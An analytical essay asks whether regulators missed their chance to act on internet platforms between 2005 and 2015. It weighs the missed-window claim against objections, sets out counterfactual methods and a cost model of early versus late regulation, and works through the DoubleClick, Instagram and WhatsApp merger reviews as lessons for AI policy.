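# Did regulators miss their chance with internet platforms? The record of 2005 to 2015 and what it shows about the timing of AI policy

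## What people mean when they say regulators missed their chance

Between 2005 and 2015, a few internet companies, most of them American, grew from start-ups into platforms that hundreds of millions of people used every month. Platforms are services such as search engines and social networks that connect users, advertisers and publishers and set the terms for them. Congress passed almost no laws written for platforms in those years, and the main European ones came later. Many politicians and campaigners now regard that as a mistake, and since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022 they have given it as a reason to regulate artificial intelligence soon. Their argument rests on the missed-window claim that a useful intervention was possible earlier, that nobody made it, and that governments can no longer make it or can do so only with far greater difficulty.

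Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, made the claim in its usual form at a Senate hearing on 16 May 2023. "Congress failed to meet the moment on social media," he said, and it now had an obligation to act on AI "before the threats and the risks become real" (Hendrix 2023, *Transcript*). Gary Marcus, a psychologist and critic of current AI who testified beside OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, added that governments had moved too slowly on social media and that "many unfortunate decisions got locked in".

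Campaigners soon applied the same lesson to other fights. In 2025, Republicans in Congress proposed to stop states from regulating AI for ten years. Amba Kak, co-executive director of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies, objected that social media had shown it to be "difficult, maybe even impossible, to catch up with this tech sector" once its business models had settled. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. State politicians make the same argument. Scott Wiener, a California state senator, defended an AI safety bill in 2024 as a chance to apply "hard lessons learned over the last decade" (quoted in Rinehart 2024, *How Tech Regulatory Approaches Have Changed, and Not for the Better*). A senator in Oregon feared "missing the boat" a second time, the state's public broadcaster reported (OPB 2026). In September 2026, Blumenthal and Josh Hawley,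 the Missouri Republican who had led the 2023 hearing with him, were still asking congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill, according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender 2026).

### Different regrets, different missed acts

Elected politicians most often regret the failure to impose safety duties on products that children use. Blumenthal spoke in 2023 of predators and toxic content. Dick Durbin, then chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee, told the same hearing that his committee had just unanimously approved four child-protection bills, on a problem that had gone almost two decades without attention. Senator Maria Cantwell has since argued, in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Experts Tell Committee AI Presents Greater Risk to Children than Social Media*, that Congress let social media harm children for a decade and must not do the same with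 AI. Lawsuits have since forced some safety duties on Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, which agreed in 2026 to pay 47 states between $12 billion and $17.1 billion and to change its design for under-age users. Kak told the AI Now Institute's audience that fines after the harm could not replace rules aimed at the business model.

Lina Khan's regret is about monopoly. She chaired the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US agency for competition and consumer protection, until early 2025. In *Lina Khan on AI and More* (Krugman, 2026), she describes digital markets as prone to tip quickly towards one company, which can then distort the markets around it unless the law makes it serve everyone on equal terms. She thinks regulators should have imposed such rules and taken a harder line on acquisitions. She sounded less than hopeful about fixing these problems late. The title of Hayward (2025),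 *You can only undo so much in three and a half years*, comes from her account of her own term, which overlapped with the FTC's long lawsuit over Facebook's purchases of Instagram and WhatsApp.

Others mean the loss of privacy. Luca Belli, who co-founded Twitter's machine-learning ethics team in 2017, argues in *AI Chatbots Need the Guardrails Social Media Never Got* (2026) that even where strong privacy laws exist, they arrived long after the companies had built their businesses on personal data. The United States still has no general federal privacy law. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, brought this up at the 2023 hearing, and Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, said Congress had failed to legislate even though the industry had asked for a law.

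Coons also regretted disinformation, citing "the demonstrably harmful impacts of social media on our last several elections". He wanted a bill to open the platforms' algorithms to researchers. Belli describes how, without such a law, companies voluntarily gave researchers access to data and then withdrew it. In 2021 Facebook suspended the accounts of New York University researchers who were studying its political advertising. Twitter ended free academic access in 2023, and Meta closed its monitoring tool CrowdTangle in 2024. The European Union has since written researcher access into its Digital Services Act.

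Some critics regret a law that Congress did pass. Section 230, enacted in 1996, shields online services from most liability for what their users post. At the 2023 hearing, Lindsey Graham, a South Carolina Republican, described a mother who reports bullying to a platform three times, gets no answer, loses her child and cannot sue. Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, called the statute "an understandable, if lamentable, case of poor foresight" in 2026 Senate testimony, reported in MacKenzie's *ARI President Brad Carson Urges Congress Not to Repeat Section 230’s Mistakes*. He partly blamed the failure to let the law change with the technology. Critics who hold this view object to early legislation as well as to delay.

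Blumenthal has made both complaints. In May 2023 he listed Section 230 among past mistakes. In July he said the mistake was "to delay and disregard the danger" (Office of Senator Richard Blumenthal, *Blumenthal Delivers Opening Remarks at Senate Hearing on Regulating Artificial Intelligence*).

Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026) make the broadest version of the claim in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*. They compare governments that stretch old laws over new industries to programmers who build up technical debt, the extra work that shortcuts in code create later. They argue that because the United States never regulated the markets beneath AI, such as search, mobile app stores and cloud computing, it now has concentration, opacity and surveillance. They want Congress to set up an expert agency to deal with these problems together.

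People who say regulators missed their chance mean different chances at different times. A critic of Section 230 is talking about a vote in Congress in 1996, two years before Google existed. Someone who thinks Facebook should never have owned Instagram is talking about a decision that a few officials made in 2012, and researchers' access to data came and went mostly after 2015. People who agree that Congress should have fixed Section 230 can also want opposite changes, and would probably have regretted each other's fix. Michael Frank's *Four Lessons from Historical Tech Regulation to Aid AI Policymaking* (Center for Strategic and International Studies, 2023) notes that Democrats want to amend the law in ways that would lead platforms to remove more content, while Republicans who suspect a liberal bias want changes that would push the other way.

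### The case that light early rules were right

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, bases its objection on that kind of disagreement. ITIF's *Will AI Regulation “Avoid Past Mistakes” or Just Make Different Ones?* starts by challenging the assumption behind the regret, that early regulation would have produced a better online world. People disagree about what a better one looks like. Some want more content removed and some want less, and some would give up free services for privacy while others would not. Even people who share a goal disagree about how to reach it. Congress has been stuck for years on whether a privacy law should let individuals sue, whether it should override state laws, and whether companies should need consent in advance. Laws that do pass can also do harm. ITIF's example is legislation against online sex trafficking that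 put sex workers in danger. ITIF doubts that policymakers who cannot settle these matters now could have settled them 20 years ago, when they knew less.

That last question is half of the Collingridge dilemma, the problem that a technology is easy to change before anyone knows its harms and hard to change afterwards. It is a strong point about speech, where the parties' demands clash. It matters much less for merger review, in which an agency checks whether an acquisition would harm competition, because the agencies already had that power and could use it without agreement in Congress. ITIF also combines two objections that need different evidence. One is that an early rule would have done damage, and the other is that nobody could have passed it. If nobody could have passed it, it was never a live option, meaning one that someone with the power to adopt it could realistically have adopted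 on what was then known. On privacy, ITIF's objection is about feasibility, since it says Congress should have passed a national law years ago. That objection still leaves reason to regret that Congress didn't pass one.

Rinehart, writing for the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a free-market think tank, defends the Clinton administration's 1997 Framework for Global Electronic Commerce by pointing to its results. The framework told governments to let the private sector lead and to avoid new restrictions. Rinehart thinks American platforms flourished because officials stuck to a short list of tasks and the courts worked out most of the rest. He calls this minimally viable regulation, which means starting with the smallest rule that meets a specific goal and adjusting it as results come in. American platforms did flourish, but a large home market and plentiful venture capital could explain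 much of that too. A bigger problem for his argument is that the framework's short list included ensuring competition and protecting privacy. Khan and Belli complain that governments failed at those tasks, so one can fully accept the 1997 philosophy and still believe that regulators missed something.

Other sceptics doubt the history. An article in The Dispatch, also carried by AEI, rejects the "simple narrative" of a hands-off era and argues that lawmakers could fill gaps in consumer-protection and discrimination law before they write AI statutes. Altman raised a different doubt in 2023, when he told Senator Amy Klobuchar that the comparison with social media was tempting but that "this is not social media", because a person uses a chatbot alone and anything false it writes still has to spread by other means.

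CSIS takes neither side. It finds as many failures as successes in earlier technology regulation, and notes that competition authorities have long had strong legal powers but a mixed record of using them. In 2023 alone, they lost two cases against acquisitions by Meta and Microsoft. CSIS also reports that in 2015, 74 per cent of Democrats and 72 per cent of Republicans thought that technology companies had a positive effect on the country. There was little party conflict over platforms at the time, which should have made a law easier to pass, but very few voters wanted one.

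### How the platforms grew

Much of the missed-window claim depends on speed and on network effects, the tendency of a service to become more valuable to each user as more people use it. A group of *n* people can form *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so 100 users have 4,950 possible connections and 1,000 users have 499,500. The value of the service grows more slowly than the number of pairs, since most people care about only a few dozen of those connections. A social network is useful to people mainly if their own friends are on it, which helps explain how Facebook could begin at a single university and still outgrow larger rivals. YouTube has a network effect across two groups, because viewers attract people who make videos and the videos attract viewers. Advertisers follow the audience on both kinds of service.

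If network effects are strong enough, the market tips, meaning that users leave the smaller services because everyone else is leaving them. An authority that acts before then can affect which service wins, or whether any wins outright. Afterwards it has to take apart a service that people use every day.

The dates and figures below for Meta's services and TikTok come from the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's opinion in *Federal Trade Commission v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (2025). Those for MySpace and Facebook's billionth user come from ITIF.

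| Year | Event |
|---|---|
| 1998 | Larry Page and Sergey Brin found Google |
| 2004 | MySpace reaches 1 million monthly users; Facebook opens to Harvard students |
| 2005 | YouTube launches |
| 2006 | Facebook opens to the general public; Google buys YouTube |
| 2009 | WhatsApp launches |
| 2010 | Instagram launches |
| 2011 | Facebook ends the year with almost 850 million monthly users; 35% of Americans own a smartphone |
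| 2012 | Facebook passes 1 billion monthly users and buys Instagram |
| 2014 | Facebook buys WhatsApp |
| 2018 | TikTok arrives in the United States |
| 2025 | More than 3 billion people use Facebook each month; more than 170 million Americans use TikTok |

Facebook grew from a student site to a billion users in eight years, and only about six of those years came after it opened to the public. If a legislature had started work on a law while the site was small and taken five years to pass it, Facebook would have been huge by the time the law passed.

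The table also includes two reasons for caution about tipping. MySpace lost its early lead, and TikTok entered long after the market had supposedly closed and still signed up half the country. The products also kept changing. In the early 2010s Facebook and Instagram mainly showed people their friends' posts. By January 2025 Americans spent only 17 per cent of their Facebook time and 7 per cent of their Instagram time on friends' content. Most of the rest went to short videos from strangers, which an AI system picks for each viewer. A rule written in 2010 around friends' posts would have needed luck to be well-aimed, meaning that it addressed the harm that later turned out to matter.

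### Who could have acted

In the United States, the FTC shares merger review with the Justice Department's antitrust division. According to CSIS, the agencies need to show only that a deal may substantially lessen competition, which is easier than proving that it has. Challenging a deal later can require different proof. When the FTC sued over Instagram and WhatsApp in 2020, it set out to prove that Facebook, now Meta, held a monopoly and had kept it by buying rivals. The court ruled in 2025 that Meta had no monopoly in the relevant market. The FTC can also pursue unfair or deceptive practices, which made it the closest thing to a federal privacy regulator. The Federal Communications Commission regulates telephone, broadcast and cable networks, and most of its rules did not apply to websites.

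Only Congress could pass a general federal privacy law or rewrite Section 230. Senator Durbin told his colleagues in 2023 that the Senate was designed to slow things down, and Wake Up To Politics, a newsletter on Washington, describes Congress as happy to let judges take the lead on technology. States could pass their own privacy and consumer laws, and their attorneys general could sue, but Section 230 overrode conflicting state laws.

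European authorities had their own powers over the same companies and did not have to wait for Washington. The European Commission, the EU's executive, reviews large mergers, enforces competition law across the union and proposes new legislation. National authorities enforce competition law in their own countries, and until the General Data Protection Regulation took effect in 2018 they enforced privacy under national laws based on a 1995 directive. Blumenthal, who blamed Congress for missing its chance, also told the 2023 hearing that on social media "Europe is ahead of us".

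## How to test a claim about a decision that was never made

The FTC, Congress and the European Commission all had some power over the platforms between 2005 and 2015, but that alone doesn't show that any of them missed its chance. For example, the claim that Congress should have passed a general privacy law in 2010 and must not repeat the mistake with AI depends on five premises, and it fails if any of them is false.

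1. The option was live. Enough members of Congress could realistically have voted for the law on what they knew in 2010.
2. The law would have been well aimed. Its drafters would have picked out the uses of data that later did the damage.
3. It would have changed the outcome. Companies would have collected less data, and would not just have put a consent box in front of the same collection.
4. Later action could not do the same at similar cost. A law passed today would have to undo businesses that grew up around the data.
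5. The lesson carries over. AI companies and the harms of AI resemble the platforms closely enough for the same delay to have the same result.

The premise about later action distinguishes a missed chance from a delay. If Congress could pass the same law about as easily today as it could have earlier, Americans have lost years of privacy, but Congress has not missed its chance.

Critics tend to dispute only one premise. ITIF's objection on privacy is about whether a different decision was a live option. Altman's objection to the social media comparison is about whether the lesson carries over to AI, so it doesn't bear on whether the FTC blundered in 2012.

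The probabilities of the premises also multiply. A person who is 80 per cent sure of each of the five, given that the ones before it hold, should be only about 33 per cent sure of the whole claim (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). Levy (2015), in *Counterfactuals, Causal Inference, and Historical Analysis*, makes the same point about long chains of cause and effect.

### Grades for liveness and effect

Liveness has four grades, which depend on what the records show.

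| Grade | What the records show |
|---|---|
| Adopted | An authority put the measure into force |
| Formally considered and rejected | The authority had the option before it, in a vote or a case file, and decided against it |
| Formally proposed but never decided | Someone introduced a bill or submitted a proposal, and no decision followed |
| Only discussed | Scholars, campaigners or officials talked about the idea, but nobody put it to the authority |

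The list of missed chances includes some measures marked "adopted". A government applied these in one country, to one company or in a weak form, and the regret is that it did not go further.

The order of the grades follows a suggestion in *The Study of Critical Junctures* (Capoccia and Kelemen 2007), which deals with the short periods when institutions are unusually open to change. Capoccia and Kelemen say that speculation about the past can stay disciplined if it keeps to options that were "available, considered, and narrowly defeated". A rejection therefore ranks above a bill that never reached a vote, because the people with the power to decide had the option before them. The ranking is rough, because the margin of defeat also matters. A measure that lost 99 to 1 was a less realistic option than a bill that died because the session ran out.

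The reason officials didn't choose an option also matters. Levy argues that if they overlooked it because of an accidental break in the flow of information, one has to change very little history to imagine them choosing it, but much more if they dropped it because they thought it too expensive or feared a political backlash. He also cites the historian Paul Schroeder, who wants scholars to examine possibilities that people at the time failed to see. So an idea that people only discussed was not necessarily hopeless, though it needs more argument. An option can also be live at some times and not at others, which is the subject of the political scientist John Kingdon's theory of policy windows.

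Each grade applies to one authority and one decision. Capoccia and Kelemen stress that a turning point for one institution may be an ordinary year for another. If the European Commission adopted a measure, that is good evidence that the measure was workable, but it does not show that the FTC could have adopted it.

An option's likely effect is graded as large, modest, small or unknown. A large effect would have changed which companies dominate a market or prevented most of the harm in question. A modest effect would have noticeably reduced the harm but left the market much as it is, and a small one would have been hard to detect. The effect is unknown when evidence is missing or conflicts. Each grade needs supporting evidence, and the best usually comes from a natural experiment, an event such as an outage or a law in one country that shows the effect of a change that wasn't made as an experiment.

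### Changing one decision and nothing else

To judge a decision's effect, one has to make a counterfactual claim about what would have happened if that decision had gone differently. Fearon's *Counterfactuals and Hypothesis Testing in Political Science* (1991) shows why this is unavoidable. Degrees of freedom equal the number of cases minus the number of possible causes minus one. The history of Facebook is one case, so even a single suspected cause leaves minus one degrees of freedom, too few to support a conclusion. The investigator has to add cases, either by imagining one in which the cause was absent or by finding real ones.

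The imagined case may be unrealistic, and the real cases may differ in other ways that affect the result. Europe and the United States, for example, differ in venture capital and the size of the home market as well as in privacy law. Levy recommends using the two methods together wherever a real case closely resembles the imagined one. Capoccia and Kelemen point out that one country may have made a decision that another only considered. But officials who act later may have learned from those who acted first, in which case the cases are not independent.

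Philip Tetlock and Aaron Belkin set out the best-known rules for judging an imagined case in a 1996 essay. Under these rules, the case must state clearly what changes and what results, rest on assumptions that fit together, rewrite as little history as possible, agree with established theory and statistics, and have some implication that an investigator can test in the real world.

It is hard to specify a counterfactual clearly. Levy gives the example of a 1914 in which Archduke Franz Ferdinand survives. Austria-Hungary's response might have depended on whether the gunman never fired or missed the archduke and killed his wife. "If the FTC had blocked the Instagram deal" is similarly incomplete. Instagram might have stayed independent, been bought by another large company or run out of money, and each outcome would have led to a different social media market.

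The rule that assumptions must fit together has produced the longest debate. The economic historian Robert Fogel calculated that without railroads the American economy would have grown only slightly more slowly in the nineteenth century. He assumed that other technologies, including the car, would have come sooner. The social theorist Jon Elster objected that any theory good enough to predict an earlier car would also predict the railroad. He concluded that a thought experiment is illegitimate if our theories rule out its starting point.

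Fearon thinks this goes too far. An event that was bound to happen can still have caused what came after it. He requires that the imagined change not bring other changes that would also have affected the result, a condition the philosopher Nelson Goodman called cotenability. Virmajoki (2020), in *Squeezing Water out of Stones. On Historical Counterfactuals*, makes a similar point with the example of a car that hits a wall at 100 kilometres an hour. To say that nobody would have been hurt at 40, we imagine that the driver chose to go slower and keep the laws of physics the same.

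Fearon expects small causes, such as a single policy decision, to meet this condition more easily than big ones such as nationalism. We can imagine the FTC suing over a merger by changing the minds of a few commissioners. But to imagine Congress passing a strict privacy law in 2010, we probably also have to imagine voters who wanted one, and very few did. If voters had cared that much about privacy, many users might have left Facebook with or without a law. It would then be a mistake to credit the law with the result, because the voters had changed as well.

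### Following the consequences

The effects of even a tidy change become harder to trace each year. Other events intervene, and some may return history to its original course. After the Vietcong attacked an American base at Pleiku in 1965, many people described the attack as a cause of American escalation in Vietnam. McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, remarked that "Pleikus are like streetcars", meaning that another would have come along soon. Levy uses the remark as a warning to look for other events that could have led to the same outcome. For a blocked merger, such an event could be another purchase, or the larger company copying a feature.

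A counterfactual can also show that a decision made little difference. Levy cites Frank Harvey's study of an imagined Al Gore presidency. Harvey examined Gore's beliefs, his likely advisers, public opinion and the failures of American intelligence, and concluded that Gore would probably have invaded Iraq too. Other scholars dispute that result, but the method would be worthless if it could only find that the past might have gone better. Levy calls self-serving counterfactuals "counterfactuals of convenience".

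The most useful safeguard is to require that a claim have testable implications. Suppose someone says that a right to move one's data to another service would have brought new rivals to Facebook in 2010. That claim assumes that people stay with a platform because they would lose their data by leaving. If so, rivals should have gained users wherever a government later created such a right. Virmajoki warns that a failed prediction doesn't settle the matter, because the fault may lie in a side assumption, such as how well the authorities enforced the right. He would rather map several possible histories under rival theories than choose one. That is sensible when the evidence supports the theories equally, but natural experiments can sometimes count against one of them.

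A missed window implies a critical juncture, which Capoccia and Kelemen define as a relatively short period in which people's choices are much more likely to affect the outcome than before or afterwards. They distinguish this from a tipping point, where a cause builds up steadily until it passes a threshold. If Facebook's network effects simply accumulated, its dominance became a little more likely every month, and there may never have been a brief period when a decision mattered much more than usual. Early action would still have been easier than late action, but it would be wrong to look for a single year in which regulators lost.

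They also warn against studying only the moments that led to change. Leaving out cases where an authority came close to acting and then drew back biases the comparison. So does leaving out the chances that governments took. A list of regrets omits cases in which an early rule worked and people forgot the problem.

### What people knew at the time

People who know how something ended tend to believe that they would have seen it coming, which psychologists call hindsight bias. In one experiment, people who had learned that the Eiffel Tower is 300 metres high remembered their earlier guesses as closer to 300 than they had been. According to Levy, knowing how a historical event turned out similarly makes people think that outcome was more probable beforehand. Experts once thought the end of the Cold War very unlikely, but some later described it as almost bound to happen.

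Facebook's dominance is also easy to see in hindsight, but an official in 2012 had watched MySpace lose its lead and could reasonably have expected Facebook to lose its own. Hindsight makes the rules that were never passed look better too, because people now wish for the ones that would fit today's harms. A legislature in 2008 would have had a much longer list to choose from, including rules against problems that later faded, and might well have picked one of those.

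Historians can test a claim about a decision that was never made by working from documents of the time. Capoccia and Kelemen want them to add "foresight" to hindsight by reconstructing what consequences people expected from each option before anyone chose. They note that options that officials discussed and rejected can leave as much evidence as those they took.

*Predicting the Past* (Gill, Trachtenberg and colleagues, 2025) proposes a stricter method, in which historians write down what they expect closed records to show, and how confident they are, before the records open. A historian who has done this can't claim afterwards to have known all along. Britain's National Archives, for example, holds back many government files for 20 years, and historians could predict their contents in the meantime. The paper also proposes tournaments in which scholars predict what newly released documents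 contain and organisers score the answers. This would be a good way to test claims about liveness, such as whether an agency's staff wanted to stop a merger. It can't test what stopping the merger would have done, because no archive holds records of events that didn't happen.

### Collingridge and the value of waiting

Hindsight bias makes people overlook the first half of the Collingridge dilemma. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge wrote that "when change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen", and that by the time the need is plain, change has become expensive, difficult and slow. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (Eguiluz, Laukyte and colleagues, 2025) quotes the passage and adds that Collingridge thought the dilemma could be overcome. He favoured controls that adapt as evidence comes in. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance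 Proposals* (Carvão, Adler and colleagues, 2026) describes a related difficulty, the "pacing problem", in which legal institutions cannot keep up with technical change.

Chesterman (2026) argues in *Architecture Without an Architect* that governments have sometimes acted too hastily and sometimes waited too long. His examples are the 2001 American moratorium on stem-cell research, after which the country fell behind, and "two decades of inaction" on social media. The social media example assumes that governments could have done something useful, which is the point in dispute.

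Delay can also weaken the case for acting at all. Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, compare regulation with lockdowns and border closures, which work best early in a pandemic, when officials know least, and may do little once the disease has spread. By the same reasoning, a rule that would fail today could still have been worth adopting ten years ago, so its failure now would not disprove the claim that regulators missed their chance.

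Economists have studied the opposite risk, of acting too early. In Robert Pindyck's work on irreversible investment, a firm can build a factory now or later but can't get its money back. Building now gives up the chance to learn more about demand before deciding, so a factory can be worth building eventually but not yet. Irreversible harm, by contrast, is a reason to act sooner, because waiting gives up the chance to prevent it. The legal scholars Jacob Gersen and Eric Posner have written about the timing of law in similar terms, since a legislature can also learn by waiting.

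### A worked example

Suppose a legislature can adopt a rule now at a cost C, which includes compliance and the value of any useful services the rule prevents. With probability p, a serious harm appears later. If the legislature has waited, the country then pays L for a late rule, which costs more than an early one because companies and users have settled into their habits, and also suffers H, the harm done in the meantime. The early rule targets the right problem with probability e. If it targets the wrong one, the harm still appears with probability p, and the country then bears L and H on top of C.

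The expected cost of waiting is p × (L + H). The expected cost of acting early is C + (1 − e) × p × (L + H). Subtracting one from the other shows that acting early pays when

C < e × p × (L + H).

Let C be 10, p be 0.5, L be 25 and H be 15, in any unit of money. Waiting then costs 0.5 × (25 + 15), or 20, on average. Acting early pays if 10 is less than e × 20, so e must exceed 0.5.

| Chance that the early rule is well aimed (e) | Expected cost of acting early | Expected cost of waiting |
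|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 24 | 20 |
| 0.5 | 20 | 20 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 20 |

The threshold for e is lower when the harm is hard to reverse and higher when the rule is. If lasting harm raises H from 15 to 55, waiting costs 40 on average and e need only exceed 0.25. If the legislature could repeal the early rule and recover half its cost whenever the harm failed to appear, the rule's expected cost would fall from 10 to 7.5, and e would need to exceed 0.375. When the harm is unlikely enough, even a perfectly aimed early rule is worse than waiting. At p = 0.2, for example, waiting costs only 8 on average, compared with 10 for the early rule.

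Hindsight also changes the calculation. Someone looking back knows that the harm appeared and which rule would have stopped it, so p and e both become 1 and acting early seems to save 30. An official who thought at the time that p was 0.5 and e was 0.4 would have expected early action to cost 22 and waiting to cost 20. That official would have been right to wait, even though the decision would look like a mistake now.

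The formula covers whether a rule would have been worth adopting, but not whether anyone could have adopted it, which has to be established from the records. It also allows for action at only two times, now and after the harm, though a legislature can usually act in between. Suppose a year of study would raise e from 0.4 to 0.8 and the cost of the rule from 10 to 12. Acting after the year would cost 16 on average, less than either acting at once or waiting for the harm. In that case, the mistake would be to stop paying attention once the year ended.

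A bad early rule costs only C in this model. In practice it can do further damage by protecting the largest companies from competitors or being hard to repeal, as critics of Section 230 complain. Even a poorly aimed early rule can help, for instance by creating an agency with trained staff and access to company data, which would make the late rule cheaper. The model also assumes that the late rule always works once adopted, which the pandemic comparison gives reason to doubt. Applying the formula to AI would require new estimates of every quantity in it.

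The formula also doesn't distinguish between the people who pay and the people who benefit. The companies bear much of C immediately and know exactly what it is, while L and H fall years later on taxpayers and users who can't yet tell that they will bear them.

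## Merger review: DoubleClick, Instagram and WhatsApp

Merger review is the simplest test of the claim that regulators missed their chance, because they could act without new laws. Between them, authorities in Washington, Brussels and London reviewed Google's purchase of the advertising company DoubleClick in 2007 and Facebook's purchases of Instagram in 2012 and WhatsApp in 2014, and they allowed all three without conditions.

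In the United States, companies planning a large deal must notify the FTC and the Justice Department and then wait, normally for 30 days. An agency with doubts can issue a "second request" for internal documents and data, and the companies can't close the deal until they have complied and waited again. The agency then does nothing, negotiates conditions or goes to court. Even if it does nothing, it can still sue years after the deal has closed.

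European authorities can prohibit a deal themselves, and the companies then have to challenge the decision in court. In Britain, the Office of Fair Trading (OFT) reviewed deals first and referred worrying cases to the Competition Commission for a longer review, until the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) replaced both in 2014. The CMA's *Facebook GIPHY Summary of Final Report* (2021) explains that the authority asks whether UK law covers the deal, whether the deal can be expected to lessen competition substantially and, if so, what to do about it. The law covers a deal if the target has enough UK turnover, or if the two companies together supply at least 25 per cent of a good or service and the deal adds to that share.

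All of these questions require a forecast. When a large company buys a start-up, officials have to predict what the start-up would have become on its own, and an American agency then has to convince a judge. In 2023 the FTC lost a case over Meta's purchase of Within, the maker of a popular virtual-reality fitness app, because the judge found too little evidence that Meta would otherwise have built its own.

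### Google and DoubleClick

Google agreed to buy DoubleClick for $3.1 billion in April 2007. Google sold search advertising and placed ads on other companies' websites, while DoubleClick made software that websites and advertisers used to deliver and track banner ads. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, asked the FTC to step in because the merged company could combine people's searches with a record of the sites they visited.

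The FTC closed its investigation in December 2007 by four votes to one. The majority found that the companies did not compete directly. Google was developing its own ad server, but the majority found that so many other firms were active that losing one possible entrant would not matter much. It also thought that rivals such as Microsoft and Yahoo had plenty of their own data. It said the FTC could not attach privacy conditions to the deal because merger law allowed it to act only against harm to competition.

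Commissioner Pamela Jones Harbour dissented because she made different predictions about the market. She expected the combined data to draw in more advertisers and websites, which would produce more data. She thought closing the case without conditions protected neither competition nor privacy. The European Commission then studied the deal in depth and cleared it in March 2008.

Later events supported Harbour's dissent. In 2016 Google dropped a promise to keep DoubleClick's browsing records apart from information that identified users. In April 2025 a federal court in Virginia ruled that Google had illegally monopolised two markets for the tools that place ads on websites, and both monopolies grew out of DoubleClick products. William Kovacic, who had voted with the majority in 2007, told the *New York Times* in 2020 that he would have challenged the deal if he had known in 2007 what he knew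 by then. However, the Virginia court held that the plaintiffs had not proved that the purchase was anticompetitive, although it had helped Google gain its power.

Blocking the deal was a fairly realistic option, since the FTC formally considered it and the decision to reject it drew a dissent. A privacy condition was much less realistic, because four commissioners believed they had no power to impose one. Blocking the deal would probably have had a modest effect. Google already had the advertisers that made its ad tools attractive to websites, and it was building a substitute for DoubleClick's software. It might have reached a similar position a few years later, though with a serious rival if a company such as Microsoft had bought DoubleClick instead.

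### Facebook and Instagram in 2012

Facebook offered $1 billion in cash and shares for Instagram in April 2012. Instagram was two years old with no revenue, and it had 80 million users by July, according to ITPro's *Facebook-Instagram merger gets US FTC approval*. Facebook's shares lost about half their value after its stock-market debut in May, so by August the offer was worth $747 million, a price that still startled analysts.

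The OFT gave the fullest public reasons for clearing the deal, in *Facebook / Instagram Inc* (2012). Out-Law (2012) reported that it was the OFT's first merger review in social media. The OFT compared Instagram and Facebook's new photo app, Camera, with apps such as Camera+, Hipstamatic and Path, and concluded that those apps put more competitive pressure on Instagram than Camera did. It then asked whether Instagram might grow into a rival social network or seller of advertising. It noted that the companies' revenue models were very different, since Facebook sold advertising and Instagram earned nothing. Other companies had told it that advertisers saw photo apps as an addition to social networks, with little appeal on their own. The OFT didn't think Instagram was uniquely placed to compete with Facebook, and it expected Google, Yahoo and Microsoft to keep competing for advertisers anyway.

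The OFT also considered whether Facebook might shut rival photo apps out of its network or stop Instagram's users from posting to other networks. It thought Facebook would have little reason to do either.

The OFT's reasoning is weakest on revenue. A start-up that is still gathering users often earns nothing, and the OFT knew that Facebook itself had built its audience before its advertising business. Because a company with no turnover can't meet the UK turnover test, the OFT could claim the case only under the share test, which requires both companies to supply the same kind of service. The OFT found enough overlap to bring the deal under UK law but didn't refer it for a longer investigation.

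The FTC's five commissioners voted unanimously in August 2012 to close their investigation of Facebook's acquisition of Instagram (FTC, 2012). They published no reasoning, but they sent letters to both companies, which the law firm Mallesons (2012) quoted in *Federal Trade Commission allows Facebook's Instagram acquisition to go ahead*. The FTC wrote that no further action was warranted "at this time", that closing the investigation was not a finding that the companies had broken no law, and that it reserved the right to act later.

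Facebook's internal emails make the decision to allow the Instagram purchase look worse. In February 2012 Mark Zuckerberg wrote to his finance chief, David Ebersman, that young networks such as Instagram "could be very disruptive to us" if they grew. Ebersman asked whether the aim of buying one would be to neutralise a competitor, gain talent or add its product to Facebook's. Zuckerberg said it was a mixture of neutralising a competitor and adding the product. Less than an hour later he wrote that he hadn't meant buying companies to stop them competing. At the 2025 trial the FTC also showed slides of his 2020 testimony that the shift from computers to phones was a "very vulnerable and dangerous time" for companies like his, and that Facebook's survival was not guaranteed.

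The public first read the Ebersman emails in July 2020, when a House of Representatives subcommittee released them. The FTC probably knew of them in 2012, because Zuckerberg told the subcommittee that the FTC had all of these documents when it voted. It is unclear what the OFT saw, because it cut confidential passages from its published decision.

If Zuckerberg was right, the commissioners failed to act on information they already had, so Collingridge's point that regulators know too little early on is less of an excuse for them. But an email about motive doesn't prove that Instagram would have become a strong rival, which is what a judge would have asked about. Challenging the deal counts as formally considered and rejected, and the five-to-none vote makes it a less plausible option than challenging DoubleClick. The OFT had an easier option, a referral to the Competition Commission, which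 required only a realistic prospect of harm and would have delayed the deal for some months while the Commission questioned the companies.

### Facebook and WhatsApp

In February 2014 Facebook agreed to pay about $19 billion for WhatsApp, a messaging app with about 450 million monthly users and very little revenue. The FTC allowed the deal in April. Its head of consumer protection wrote to both companies that WhatsApp had to keep its privacy promises to users, who had joined a service that showed no ads and collected little data.

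WhatsApp's sales were too small to meet the usual EU thresholds, but three member states could have reviewed the deal separately, so Facebook asked the European Commission to handle it for all of them. The Commission cleared it in October 2014 after a short first-stage review. It found that Facebook's Messenger and WhatsApp were not close competitors, that many people used both, and that users could switch easily. It also asked whether Facebook might use WhatsApp data for its advertising. Facebook replied that it couldn't reliably match WhatsApp accounts to Facebook accounts automatically.

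In August 2016 WhatsApp announced that it would link its users' phone numbers to their Facebook accounts. The Commission found that the matching had already been possible in 2014 and that Facebook staff had known this. In May 2017 it fined Facebook €110 million, less than one per cent of the purchase price, for giving misleading information. It left the clearance in place because in 2014 it had also assessed what would happen if Facebook combined the data and had found no harm to competition.

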